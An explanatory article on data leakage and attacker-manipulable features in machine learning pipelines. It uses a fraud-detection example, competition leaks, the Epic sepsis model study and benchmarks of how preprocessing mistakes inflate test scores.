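# Data leakage and manipulable features as security weaknesses in machine learning pipelines

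## How a prediction pipeline works and who can touch its data

A machine learning model is a formula that turns measurements, called features, into a prediction. A computer sets the numbers in the formula by fitting them to past examples. Banks use such models to block payments on stolen cards, and antivirus companies use them to detect malicious files. The pipeline is the whole process of producing the features, fitting the model and using it.

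Two flaws in the features can make a model unsafe to rely on even when it does well in tests. Data leakage occurs when the people who build or test the model give it information that it won't have when it must predict, which makes the model look better than it is. A manipulable feature is a value that an interested party can change for less than the change is worth to them, which lets them defeat the model on purpose.

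In an invented example, a payment company runs a fraud detector at online checkouts. When a customer presses "pay", the detector scores the payment before the company approves it, using six features: the amount, the age of the customer's account, a device identifier, the merchant's category, whether the billing and shipping addresses match, and the number of disputes on the card in the last 30 days. The dispute count stored in the company's database is flawed because a later job recomputes it with the complaints received by then, including any dispute over this payment. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes a similar, real card-fraud model with 14 real-time features, including account age, a check on the card's security code and two fraud rates for the merchant. In that model's data, 1.83% of payments were fraudulent.

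### From a purchase to a row of numbers

A raw payment record has only a few fields, but several parties supply them. *Baseline feature transformation*, part of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook with code and simulated payments, starts from rows like this one: customer 596 paid about 57 at terminal 3156, half a minute after midnight on 1 April 2018, and the payment was genuine. The customer chooses the amount and the shop, the shop's equipment sends the terminal number, and the payment company's servers record the time.

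The last entry, genuine or fraudulent, is the label, and nobody knows it when the payment happens. It becomes known when a cardholder complains or an investigator looks into the case. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* assumes a delay of one week as a first approximation, since most labels are known by then, though some frauds stay hidden for months. Payments that nobody disputes end up in the history as genuine, even if they were fraudulent.

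Preprocessing turns raw records into model inputs. Customer 596 isn't "less" than customer 714 in any useful sense, so the Handbook's code replaces the identifiers with summaries: how many payments this customer made over the last 1, 7 and 30 days, how large they were on average, and what share of the terminal's recent payments were frauds. The fraud share needs care, because the labels behind it arrive late. The code therefore shifts the window back by a week. For the 30-day figure it computes

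$$\text{risk} = \frac{F_{37} - F_{7}}{N_{37} - N_{7}}$$

where $F$ counts the frauds and $N$ the payments at that terminal over the last 37 or the last 7 days. Without the shift, the window would run right up to the present payment and count that payment's own label. The disputes field in the checkout detector goes wrong in much the same way.

The next step is feature selection, which means choosing the quantities the model may use. The Handbook's first model uses 15 features, the payment amount and 14 computed ones. Engineers may choose features by hand or have a program rank the candidates by how well each one separates fraudulent from genuine payments in the historical data. Such a ranking would put the recomputed disputes field at or near the top.

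### Training and testing

Training means searching for the numbers in the formula that give the smallest errors on labelled history. The Handbook's smallest example is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, which the code fits to one week of simulated payments: 67,240 of them, 598 fraudulent. One of the questions in the fitted tree is whether the amount exceeds 218.67. The simulator had made every payment above 220 a fraud, so the training recovered the rule almost exactly from examples alone, at the price of two genuine payments on the wrong side of the line. (A thief who learned of the cut-off would spend 210.)

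A model's score on its own training data means little because the model has already been fitted to those records, as the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* explains (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). Engineers therefore fit the model on a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and make the final estimate on a test set used for neither step. When the dataset is small, the score from a single split depends heavily on chance, so engineers usually use k-fold cross-validation. With k = 5, they divide the records into five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each part has been held out once, and average the five scores.

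All of these schemes require every step that computes something from the data to leave out the records used for scoring. Baygin and colleagues apply this condition to the whole procedure, not only to the model. An engineer who fills gaps in the amount column with the average over the entire dataset violates it, if only slightly.

Random folds also ignore the order of payments, so a model would train on Thursday's payments and be tested on Tuesday's. The Fraud Detection Handbook uses payments from 25 to 31 July for training and payments from 8 to 14 August for testing, with a week left out between them to represent the delay in labels. The code also removes cards from the test set once their fraud would have been discovered, since a real company would have blocked them. That leaves 58,264 test payments, 385 of them fraudulent. To get more than one estimate, an engineer can shift all these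 periods back in time and repeat the process, which the handbook's *Validation strategies* calls prequential validation.

### Scores, the threshold and AUC

The detector outputs a score, which engineers often read as a probability of fraud. The company blocks payments that score above a chosen detection threshold and lets the rest through. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments. A thief only needs to keep a payment's score below the threshold, because a payment just under it goes through just as one that scores zero does.

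Researchers who want to compare models without fixing a threshold mostly use AUC, short for "area under the curve". Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, gives the reading that is easiest to work with: AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a fraud) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one,

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{fraud}) > s(\text{genuine})\big)$$

with ties counting half. The Handbook's test week has 385 frauds and 57,879 genuine payments, which makes about 22.3 million pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs that the model puts in the right order. Coin flips would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

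A detector with a high AUC can still raise more false alarms than true ones. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* to performance measures calls AUC the de facto standard in fraud detection and warns that it misleads when the positive class is rare. For example, in the same test week, a model that caught every fraud but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments would have an AUC of at least 0.99, yet it would raise about 579 false alarms and 385 true ones.

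A second problem, more important for security, is that AUC on stored data does not reveal whether features are leaked or manipulable. A leaked feature raises the AUC, which looks like success. Manipulable features go unnoticed because the frauds in a stored test set were committed by thieves who had never encountered the model and had no reason to work around it.

### In use, and back to training

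A deployed model scores live payments, usually alongside other controls. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a system in which a payment first passes security checks at the terminal (the PIN, the balance, the number of attempts) and then fixed blocking rules, all within milliseconds. The fitted model and some hand-written scoring rules run just after the payment is approved, in time to block the card before the next fraud. Investigators call cardholders about the most suspicious payments and feed their verdicts back into the system as labels. They can check only a few alerts a day.

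Engineers use those labels to monitor the model and to retrain it. When monitoring, they compare the model's recent scores and errors with what they expected, because spending habits and thieves' methods change over time (this change is called drift). When retraining, they fit the model again on newer history. Retraining gives outsiders a way to influence the model, because new payments, including fraudulent ones that nobody noticed, become part of its training data.

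A pipeline's designers choose its prediction time, the moment when the model must produce its output, and this choice determines which data counts as future information. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) proposes a second detector that checks a payment again after it has gone through. More payments are often made with a card between the first fraud and the block, and the second detector uses them as evidence. These later payments are legitimate inputs for that detector, but they would be leakage in a model that has to produce its output at checkout.

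### Two meanings of "data leakage"

From here on, "data leakage" has only its statistical meaning, which is that a model gets information it should not have. In security, the term more often means that private information gets out, as when someone steals a customer table or questions a model to work out whose records it was trained on. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies such attacks on models as "privacy compromise" in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

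The NIST taxonomy also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and ordinary leakage is one of them. It usually starts as an unintentional mistake in a database query. Leakage still matters for security because a company that believes an inflated test score will deploy a weak detector against real thieves.

### The attacker

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. An attacker may want to make the system unusable for others, make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker, or extract private information. Card thieves mostly want the system to wrongly approve their transactions.

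Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, including its training data, to black-box, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A thief at a checkout is close to the black-box end, because each attempt returns only an approval or a decline and may use up a stolen card. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might know which features the system computes but not the model itself, as a former employee of the payment company would. NIST singles out finance as a field where the gray-box assumption matters.

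NIST lists these attacker capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at prediction time, and the ability to send queries. Of the attacks these allow, evasion and poisoning matter most for features. In evasion, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that the model's prediction is wrong. In poisoning, the attacker changes training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants.

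That list includes control over inputs as a single capability, but the thief controls only some of the fields in a payment record. The thief enters the shipping address but can't control when the account was opened, so one has to assess each field separately.

### Two questions for each feature

For every feature in the checkout detector one can ask whether the value exists at prediction time, and who can change it.

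| Feature | Does the value exist at checkout? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | The thief, by buying less, which also brings in less |
| Account age | Yes | Nobody quickly; a thief must wait, or take over an old account |
| Device identifier | Yes | The thief, cheaply, by resetting the device or faking the identifier |
| Merchant category | Yes | The thief only by shopping elsewhere; a dishonest merchant, when registering |
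| Billing and shipping address match | Yes | The thief, who types the shipping address but must then get hold of the parcel |
| Disputes in the last 30 days, as recomputed later | No | The cardholder, who files the dispute afterwards; not the thief |

The answers in the two columns are independent. Account age does reasonably well on both. The device identifier is available before the decision, so a leakage check wouldn't flag it, but a thief can change it in a minute. The disputes field records complaints that the thief can't prevent, but they come after the decision.

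A feature can be both leaky and manipulable. Suppose the shop's warehouse overwrites the shipping address whenever a customer redirects a parcel. A thief enters the victim's own address at checkout, so the billing and shipping addresses match, and redirects the parcel the next day. The stored record now shows a mismatch, and a model trained on such records will treat mismatches as a strong sign of fraud. But the mismatch is absent at checkout, and the thief controls whether it appears later.

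The second column also depends on which fraudsters the company is worried about. Some cardholders buy something and then deny the purchase to get their money back. The entry for disputes would be different for these fraudsters, because they file the disputes themselves.

Fixing one fault does not fix the other. The company could rebuild the disputes field to count only complaints already on file at the moment of payment. This would remove the leak, because the value would exist at checkout. But a thief could then keep the count at zero by using freshly stolen cards, whose owners haven't noticed the theft yet.

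## When information counts as leaked

The leaky disputes field in the checkout detector and its repaired version have the same name and nearly the same description, so a definition of leakage can't rely on the column alone. *Leakage in Data Mining*, a 2011 conference paper by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich that later researchers treat as the formative account, bases its definition on legitimacy. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the outcome the model has to predict) "which should not be legitimately available to mine from". In the paper's simplest example, a model receives the day's weather as an input and learns that "it rains on rainy days".

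### What makes a value legitimate

*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) treats a feature's legitimacy as dependent on what the prediction is for. In this view, a feature that causes the outcome is always legitimate, but a feature that is only correlated with the outcome can also be legitimate if it helps with the real prediction. For example, a payment company may use the language setting of a customer's browser to predict fraud, even though the setting doesn't cause fraud.

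For predictions about the future, Rosset and colleagues state a condition in terms of time. The model makes its prediction at time $t(x)$ from the features $x$, and the outcome $y$ follows only later, at $t(x)+\Delta t$. The training data consist of past examples $(x_i, y_i)$. To avoid leakage, someone must have observed every value in $x_i$ by the time $t(x_i)$, and no later update may have altered it. If $a_{ij}$ is the moment at which feature $j$ of example $i$ took on the value now stored, the condition is

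$$a_{ij} \le t(x_i) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Kaufman and colleagues call this the no-time-machine requirement. According to the 2009 paper, meeting it guarantees that there is no leakage, though constantly updated databases make it hard to meet. The guarantee depends on the choice of $t(x)$. In an example from BigDATAwire (2020), a trip planner can use current traffic to estimate a journey starting now, but an estimate made the day before cannot use it.

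Information can also leak through the choice of examples, even when every feature is clean. Suppose a thief uses one card five times within an hour, and random folds put four of those payments in the training set and one in the test set. The model then learns from labels that the company obtained only weeks after the payment it is tested on. The 2012 journal version of *Leakage in data mining* proposes a "learn-predict separation", in which engineers first control what the data may contain and then keep whatever the model learns from apart from the cases it has to predict. It also emphasizes datasets whose examples are not independent of each other, as is normal with payments, since one thief or one hacked shop produces many of them.

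Engineers can also bring knowledge of the test period into a model's design. If an engineer builds a gift-card feature because they remember that gift-card fraud surged last November, a test on that month's payments will overstate the model's performance, even though every value in the feature was known at the time. Data Science for Social Good's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) calls this a gray area because teams want to use everything they know about their field.

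### A contest won on patient numbers

KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancer in mammograms. Siemens Medical Solutions supplied data from 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer, and described each suspicious spot in the images by its position and 117 unexplained numbers. Rosset and colleagues, who won, noticed when they first explored the data that a patient's identification number predicted cancer. The numbers fell into three ranges:

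| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

All 18 cancer patients in the highest range had ID numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, and only three healthy patients had numbers in that interval. The pattern held in the test data, so the team added it to its model. They guessed that the ranges came from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre and a treatment clinic. The organisers later explained that they had pooled patients from different periods to get more cancer cases.

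Exploiting this leak took some initiative, because nobody would normally give a cancer model the patient number. In another contest that year, run by INFORMS, a society for operations research, a model could learn to use a leak without anyone intending it. Entrants had to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, so patients with no other diagnosis were left with entries marked as medical that listed no condition. Every such entry in the test data was a pneumonia case.

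Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, estimated that the gap alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's whole model and 0.88 for their own. When they removed the gap as an explicit feature, a model built with their automatic feature-construction software still scored 0.88, probably because the software had picked up the gap in some other way. An entrant who never examined the records could have submitted that model and mistaken its score for evidence of medical insight.

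### Kapoor and Narayanan's wider definition

Leaks of this sort also turn up in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in the work of their own fields, and sorted the errors into three groups:

- The researchers did not keep training and test data cleanly separate.
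- The model used features that were not legitimate, such as a proxy for the outcome.
- The test set did not come from the population that the scientific claim was about.

Lack of separation and illegitimate features correspond closely to what Kaufman and colleagues describe. An unsuitable test set fits their definition less well. Suppose the payment company tests its new detector only on payments that its old blocking rules let through. No forbidden information reaches the model, but the score is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on payments the old rules blocked. Kapoor and Narayanan want to know whether a reported score supports the claim built on it, so it makes sense for them to count such a test as leakage. Kaufman and colleagues' narrower definition is more useful for assessing a single feature.

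*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) uses "feature-to-target leakage" for what others call target leakage, and includes cases where someone constructed the target from the features. For example, if a company labels every payment above 1,000 from a new device as "suspicious" and then trains a model to predict that label from the amount and the age of the device, the model will recover the company's rule and score almost perfectly.

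The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) listed 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The journal version listed 294, also in 17 fields. The project's Princeton University web page, which has the same title as the preprint, now lists 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews, in a table last updated in May 2024.

These figures don't measure how common the errors are, because the list includes only reviews that found errors and grows when somebody checks another field. One review of studies that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes found errors in 156 of the 171 papers it examined, and those 156 make up nearly a quarter of the 648 papers on the list. A neuroimaging review found errors in 18 of 122. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider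 the total a vast underestimate. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medicine puts more effort into checking published work.

Illegitimate features are probably undercounted more than the other errors. Only seven of the 41 reviews report them, and four report temporal leakage, while most of the rest concern missing or faulty separation of training and test data. A reviewer can often spot a missing test set from the methods section, but has to know the subject and the database to see that a feature reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan's own work on civil war prediction also suggests that such errors are undercounted. They found leakage in four prominent papers, one of which used proxies for the outcome, and nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than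 decades-old logistic regression.

### How later values get into earlier rows

Temporal leakage mostly comes from databases that work as intended. A shop's order system, for example, is meant to show the current state of each order, so it overwrites the old state. Leakage occurs when an engineer reads the table months later as if it described each order at the moment of purchase.

Some fields get their values after the date on the row, which engineers call backfilling. *How do I handle time correctness to prevent data leakage*, a documentation page from the prediction software vendor Kumo, gives two examples. A table may record the number of items sold by the end of the week under a timestamp from the start of the week. A customer table may have a column for the time of first purchase that stays empty until the customer buys something, so a model predicting who will become a buyer can get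 the answer from whether the column is filled.

Rosset and colleagues encountered a form of leakage at IBM when predicting which companies would buy its products in 2007. Text from the companies' websites improved the model a great deal, but the team could only get the websites as they stood at the time of the study. Companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere often mentioned it on their sites, so the word "WebSphere" predicted the purchase of WebSphere. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand and acknowledged that subtler traces might remain.

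Preprocessing can leak later values into earlier records even when every date in the database is correct. Suppose a merchant's daily fraud rate is 1% on Monday, missing on Tuesday and Wednesday, and 4% on Thursday. A script that interpolates by drawing a straight line across the gap fills in 2% and 3%. The rate attached to Tuesday's payments is then higher because of frauds committed on Thursday. Repeating Monday's 1% until a new figure arrives would be cruder but legitimate, because it uses only earlier data.

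Smoothing has the same problem if the window is centred. A centred seven-day average for day $t$ and its safe counterpart are

$$\bar r^{\text{centred}}_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=-3}^{3} r_{t+k}, \qquad \bar r^{\text{past}}_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} r_{t-k}.$$

The centred version uses the current day, which isn't over, and three days that haven't happened yet. temporalcv's *Feature Engineering Safety Guide* for time-series forecasting recommends shifting the series by one step before averaging, which produces the version on the right. The guide gives a similar warning about percentile ranks. If an engineer ranks a payment from early November against all payments of the Christmas season, the rank depends on how much people spent in December. The engineer should compute the percentiles on the training period and apply them unchanged to later payments.

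### One join, done wrong and then right

Most features in a fraud model come from a join, a database operation that attaches information from one table to the rows of another. *Point-in-Time Correctness*, a page of software documentation, describes a join that attaches each customer's total spending to each of their payments. A payment made on 5 January 2024 receives a total that includes purchases from 6 and 7 January, because the join matches rows by customer and ignores the date.

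The disputes field needs more care, since each dispute has several dates. In an invented case, a thief pays with a stolen card at 10:00 on 3 March 2026. By April, the table of disputes for that card has four entries:

| Date of the disputed payment | Cardholder complained | Entry reached the detector's database |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 20 February | 21 February |
| 25 February | 2 March | 4 March |
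| 27 February | 5 March | 6 March |
| 3 March (the payment to be scored) | 9 March | 10 March |

An engineer building training data in April wants the number of disputes in the 30 days before the payment, so from 1 February on. If she matches on the card and selects by the date of the disputed payment, the query returns 4, and one of the four is the complaint about this very payment. If she selects by the date of the complaint, she gets 2. That is still one too many, because the complaint of 2 March was lying in another department's system on the morning of 3 March and the detector could not have read it. The correct query selects by the date of arrival:

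- Wrong: same card, and 1 February ≤ date of disputed payment ≤ 3 March. Result: 4.
- Right: same card, and 1 February ≤ date of arrival ≤ 3 March, 10:00. Result: 1.

With the wrong query, every fraud that a cardholder reported has a dispute count of at least one, while most genuine payments have zero. A model trained on this data will treat a zero as strong evidence that a payment is genuine. At a live checkout, nobody has yet disputed the payment, so a thief's payment with a newly stolen card has a count of zero and gets a low fraud score. The leak inflates the test result and makes the model worse at detecting the most common kind of thief.

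Software can run the correct query automatically. Chalk's *Temporal consistency*, another vendor's documentation, describes a system in which the engineer sets a separate "now" for each row, such as a year ago for one and 30 days ago for another, and receives the features as they were at that time. With such a tool, a team can compute a new feature for old payments without leakage, as long as the database has kept the old values. If the shop had overwritten them, no query could recover them. Rosset and colleagues had this problem with the websites.

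### Inputs that arrive in time and still give the answer away

A feature can leak the target even if it was recorded before the prediction is made. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, part of a course on machine learning, gives the example of a 2018 study that predicted new cases of hypertension. The disputed feature is medication that lowers blood pressure. A prescription from March is on file in April, so the no-time-machine requirement allows a model to use it in April to predict hypertension over the following year. But most people who take these drugs do so because a doctor has already found high blood pressure. If the record lacks the formal diagnosis, the model will predict a disease that the patient and the doctor already know about.

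The objection is weaker if the prescriptions are used for a different purpose. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for heart failure, irregular heartbeat or migraine, and for those patients the prescription may help predict future blood pressure. An insurer that wants to estimate next year's spending on hypertension has good reason to use the prescriptions. But the feature is illegitimate for a clinic that wants to find people at risk before they are treated.

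The Epic sepsis model, a commercial system that many American hospitals use, provides better evidence of this problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often already suspects an infection. The order is in the record when the model computes its next score, so it meets the condition $a_{ij} \le t(x_i)$. The score the doctor then receives partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

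Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model could do without such help. They took 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recorded when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, on a shrinking set of its predictions:

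| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The AUC depended on which order was used as the cutoff. Counting only predictions made before fluids were ordered barely changed it (0.61), but counting only those made before a blood culture was ordered lowered it to 0.53. Doctors tend to order cultures when their suspicion is strong.

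Leaked suspicion accounts for only part of the drop, because a model that predicts earlier also has less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Because this model didn't use orders, its loss of 0.09 suggests that scarce early data account for a good part of the Epic model's loss of 0.15. The study also covers only one medical centre. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations, with different workflows, had published on the model's positive effect on patients. The model could have this effect even if its early predictions are poor,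 since an alert may speed up treatment that a doctor is still considering.

The usual test of sepsis models uses predictions made before the onset of sepsis. It obeys the time rule but takes the wrong moment as $t(x)$. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which many models use for their labels. A prediction made three hours before that onset would count as early in the usual test, but it would come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started antibiotics. The guarantee in the 2009 paper therefore holds only if the prediction time is a moment when the answer can still change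 what someone does.

In fraud detection, a field showing that an analyst has opened a case on a card is similar to the antibiotic order. The field is available before the next payment, and it predicts fraud very well because the analyst already suspects fraud. A detector that decides whether to block the next payment should use this field, but one meant to find frauds that analysts have missed should not.

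### Strong predictors that are legitimate

A feature can predict well without being leaked. If a cardholder reports a card stolen at nine in the morning and someone tries to pay with it at ten, the report is almost enough on its own to identify the payment as fraud, and a checkout detector that ignored it would be badly designed. The same "reported stolen" column leaks if the engineer fills it in for last year's payments using each card's status today. The cut-off on payment amount in the Fraud Detection Handbook's decision tree was legitimate because the amount is known at checkout. A very high score is a good reason to investigate a feature, but it isn't enough to show that the feature is leaked.

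Whether information counts as leaked can depend on the task, even where time plays no part. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) points out that the background of a photograph is spurious information for many image-recognition tasks but relevant when the task is to tell day from night. IBM's *What is data leakage in machine learning?* gives an example of target leakage in which a card-fraud model is trained with a column recording chargebacks, where a bank takes the money back from the merchant after a complaint. The same information is not leaked in a model that helps a merchant decide which chargebacks to contest, because the chargeback has already happened when the model is used.

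Rosset and colleagues argue that even the patient numbers from KDD Cup 2008 may be legitimate, depending on how a patient came to have a number in a given range. If she got it because she had cancer, as seems to have happened in the contest, the number leaks the outcome. If the ranges stood for regions with different cancer rates, a model for use across those regions could properly use them, although the region itself would make a better feature. The column of numbers could be identical in both cases.

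## How preprocessing and feature selection leak, and by how much

A test score can be too high even when every column in the data is legitimate. Preprocessing steps derive information from the data, such as an average for filling in missing values, a list of the best features or a fraud rate for each merchant. If an engineer runs such a step on all the rows before setting some aside for testing, information from the test rows leaks into the model.

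How much leakage inflates the score depends on what information from the test rows reaches training. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) distinguishes unsupervised steps, which use only the feature values, from supervised steps, which also use the labels. Engineers can leak even more by letting whole test rows into the training set or by repeatedly changing the model until its test score improves.

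Two preprints compare several of these mistakes under one method. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 public datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the median one having 1,901 rows and 18 features. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used eight small datasets, five mistakes, three kinds of model and five random splits, which makes 600 comparisons. Both authors ran each pipeline twice on the same splits, once correctly and once with a single mistake planted in it, and took the difference in AUC:

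| Mistake | What crosses the split | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all rows | Feature values | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all rows | Feature values | – | −0.001 |
| Selecting features on all rows | Labels, through the choice of columns | +0.001, or +0.018 where features exceed a tenth of rows | +0.019 |
| Target encoding on all rows | Labels, inside a feature | +0.021 | +0.024 |
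| Copies of test rows in the training set | Whole rows with labels | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
| Best of ten configurations on the test set | Labels, through the choice of model | +0.040 | – |
| Best of ten random seeds | Labels, through the choice of run | +0.045 | – |

A dash means the author reports no figure. A gain of 0.02 would correctly order about 446,000 more pairs in the Fraud Detection Handbook's test week.

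### Scaling and filling gaps

Payment amounts run into the thousands while a count of disputes rarely passes three, and some models work badly with such unequal ranges. Engineers therefore standardise each feature,

$$z = \frac{x - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. If they compute the mean over all $N$ rows, a held-out payment contributes $x/N$ to it. In a dataset of 1,901 payments that average 60, one held-out payment of 1,000 raises the mean by about 0.5. That shift is the same for every row, so it can hardly change which payments the model ranks above others, and no label has crossed the split. A median for filling gaps moves even less.

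Roth found that fitting these preprocessing steps on the full data never raised the AUC by more than 0.005. Removing outliers made no difference, and principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few, added 0.001. A chain of scaling, encoding and principal component analysis scored 0.007 lower than the clean version. Even in samples of 50 rows, scaling added 0.005.

Moscovich and Rosset proved that selecting the highest-variance features before cross-validation can distort the result, even though this filter ignores the labels. Statisticians used to regard such steps as harmless in principle. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, allows an engineer to pick the top 1,000 features this way because a filter that ignores the labels does not give them "an unfair advantage".

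In one case analysed mathematically, an outcome depends on $p$ random features, each with variance 1 and a random coefficient. The engineer keeps only the feature with the largest sum of squares over $n$ training rows and one validation row, then fits a line through the training rows. The selected feature tends to be one on which the validation row has an extreme value. At an extreme value, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the prediction, so the leak makes the validation error higher than the error on new rows.

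The bias vanishes as $n$ grows with $p$ fixed. If $p$ grows while $n$ stays fixed, the bias approaches $p/n$ and has no upper limit. But the outcome's variance in this setting is $p$, so relative to that variance the bias approaches only $1/n$, or 5% with 20 training rows. Even so, in one of the paper's simulations, with 100 features and 20 to 25 training rows, the validation error wrongly suggested that always predicting zero was better than using the trained model.

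Merging rare categories can push the error the other way. Suppose a model predicts some quantity from the merchant alone, each of 20 merchants has its own fixed value, and the values have mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer has 20 training rows and one held-out row, puts every merchant with a single row into a "rare" group, and predicts 0 for that group. The held-out row counts towards its merchant's total, so one training row from the same merchant is enough to keep that merchant out of the rare group. A new payment gets no such help, because its merchant needs two rows that are already in the data. By Moscovich and Rosset's formulas, the held-out row lands in the rare group with probability

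$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{20} \approx 0.36$$

and a new payment with probability 0.72. The prediction is exact outside the rare group, so these two numbers are also the mean squared errors. Validation reports half the true error, and no label was involved.

These results are consistent with the near-zero averages. The proof shows that a bias can exist, in either direction, and its worst examples have a few dozen rows, while Roth's median dataset has nearly two thousand. Biases of opposite sign also cancel in an average. On Sharma's individual datasets, the change in AUC from filling gaps with the overall medians ranged from −0.65 to +0.14 percentage points. Neither benchmark reports results for variance filters or for merging rare categories, so the averages provide little evidence about those two steps. The rare-category bias disappears only when the number of rows per category grows.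 A payment company can't count on that, because it gains new merchants along with new payments.

Preprocessing the whole dataset before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset reviewed a year and a half of papers in *Science* and found 20 that used cross-validated prediction, seven of which had preprocessed the data this way.

### Feature selection on pure noise

In the best-known demonstration of a supervised leak, Hastie and colleagues take 50 cases, half in each class, and give each case 5,000 features of random numbers, so no model can do better than 50% error on new cases. They then choose the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class over all 50 cases, and cross-validate a classifier that uses only those features.

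In a table of 5,000 random columns and 50 cases, each column's correlation with the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{49} \approx 0.14$. The 100 columns most strongly correlated with the class, the top 2%, typically have correlations above roughly 0.33 in absolute value, with an average near 0.37, by chance alone.

With five folds, ten cases are held out each time. The chosen columns line up with the class over all 50 cases, and those ten are among them. Consider a very simple classifier that adds up a case's 100 values, after flipping the sign of each column whose correlation in the training folds is negative. For a held-out case, the sum leans towards the correct class by about

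$$100 \times 0.37 = 37,$$

while its random scatter has a standard deviation of only about 9. The lean is four times the scatter, so the classifier gets practically every held-out case right. For a new case, the same columns have no connection with the class. The lean is zero and the classifier is right half the time.

Cross-validation misses the problem because it repeats only the last and least important step. Most of the fitting happened earlier, when the engineer used all the labels to choose 100 of the 5,000 columns. If the engineer instead chose the columns again in each round, using only the 40 training cases, chance correlations in those cases would not carry over to the held-out cases, and the reported error would be about 50%, as it should be.

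Leakage from feature selection has affected real studies. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) examined cancer diagnosis from gene activity, where researchers have few tumour samples but measurements of possibly thousands of genes. Later work on gene selection, such as *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, treats the bias described in the 2002 paper as the most severe kind.

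Leakage from feature selection grows with the number of features per row. Extra noise columns make it more likely that some will correlate with the label by chance, while extra rows weaken those chance correlations. With 5,000 cases instead of 50, the 2% of noise columns most correlated with the label would have correlations starting at 0.033, too weak to leak much. Roth's figures follow this pattern. On 72 ordinary datasets, selecting features before the split added 0.001 to the AUC. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows.

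Most of Sharma's original datasets had few features for their size, but Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each one to make the effect measurable, then selected at most the 25 best columns. Iris, a classic dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, became a table with 154 columns, and the leak raised its AUC by 4.94 percentage points. After the additions, seven of the eight datasets had more than one feature for every ten rows. Roth measured an effect of 1.8 points for datasets in that range, which agrees rather well with Sharma's average of 1.93.

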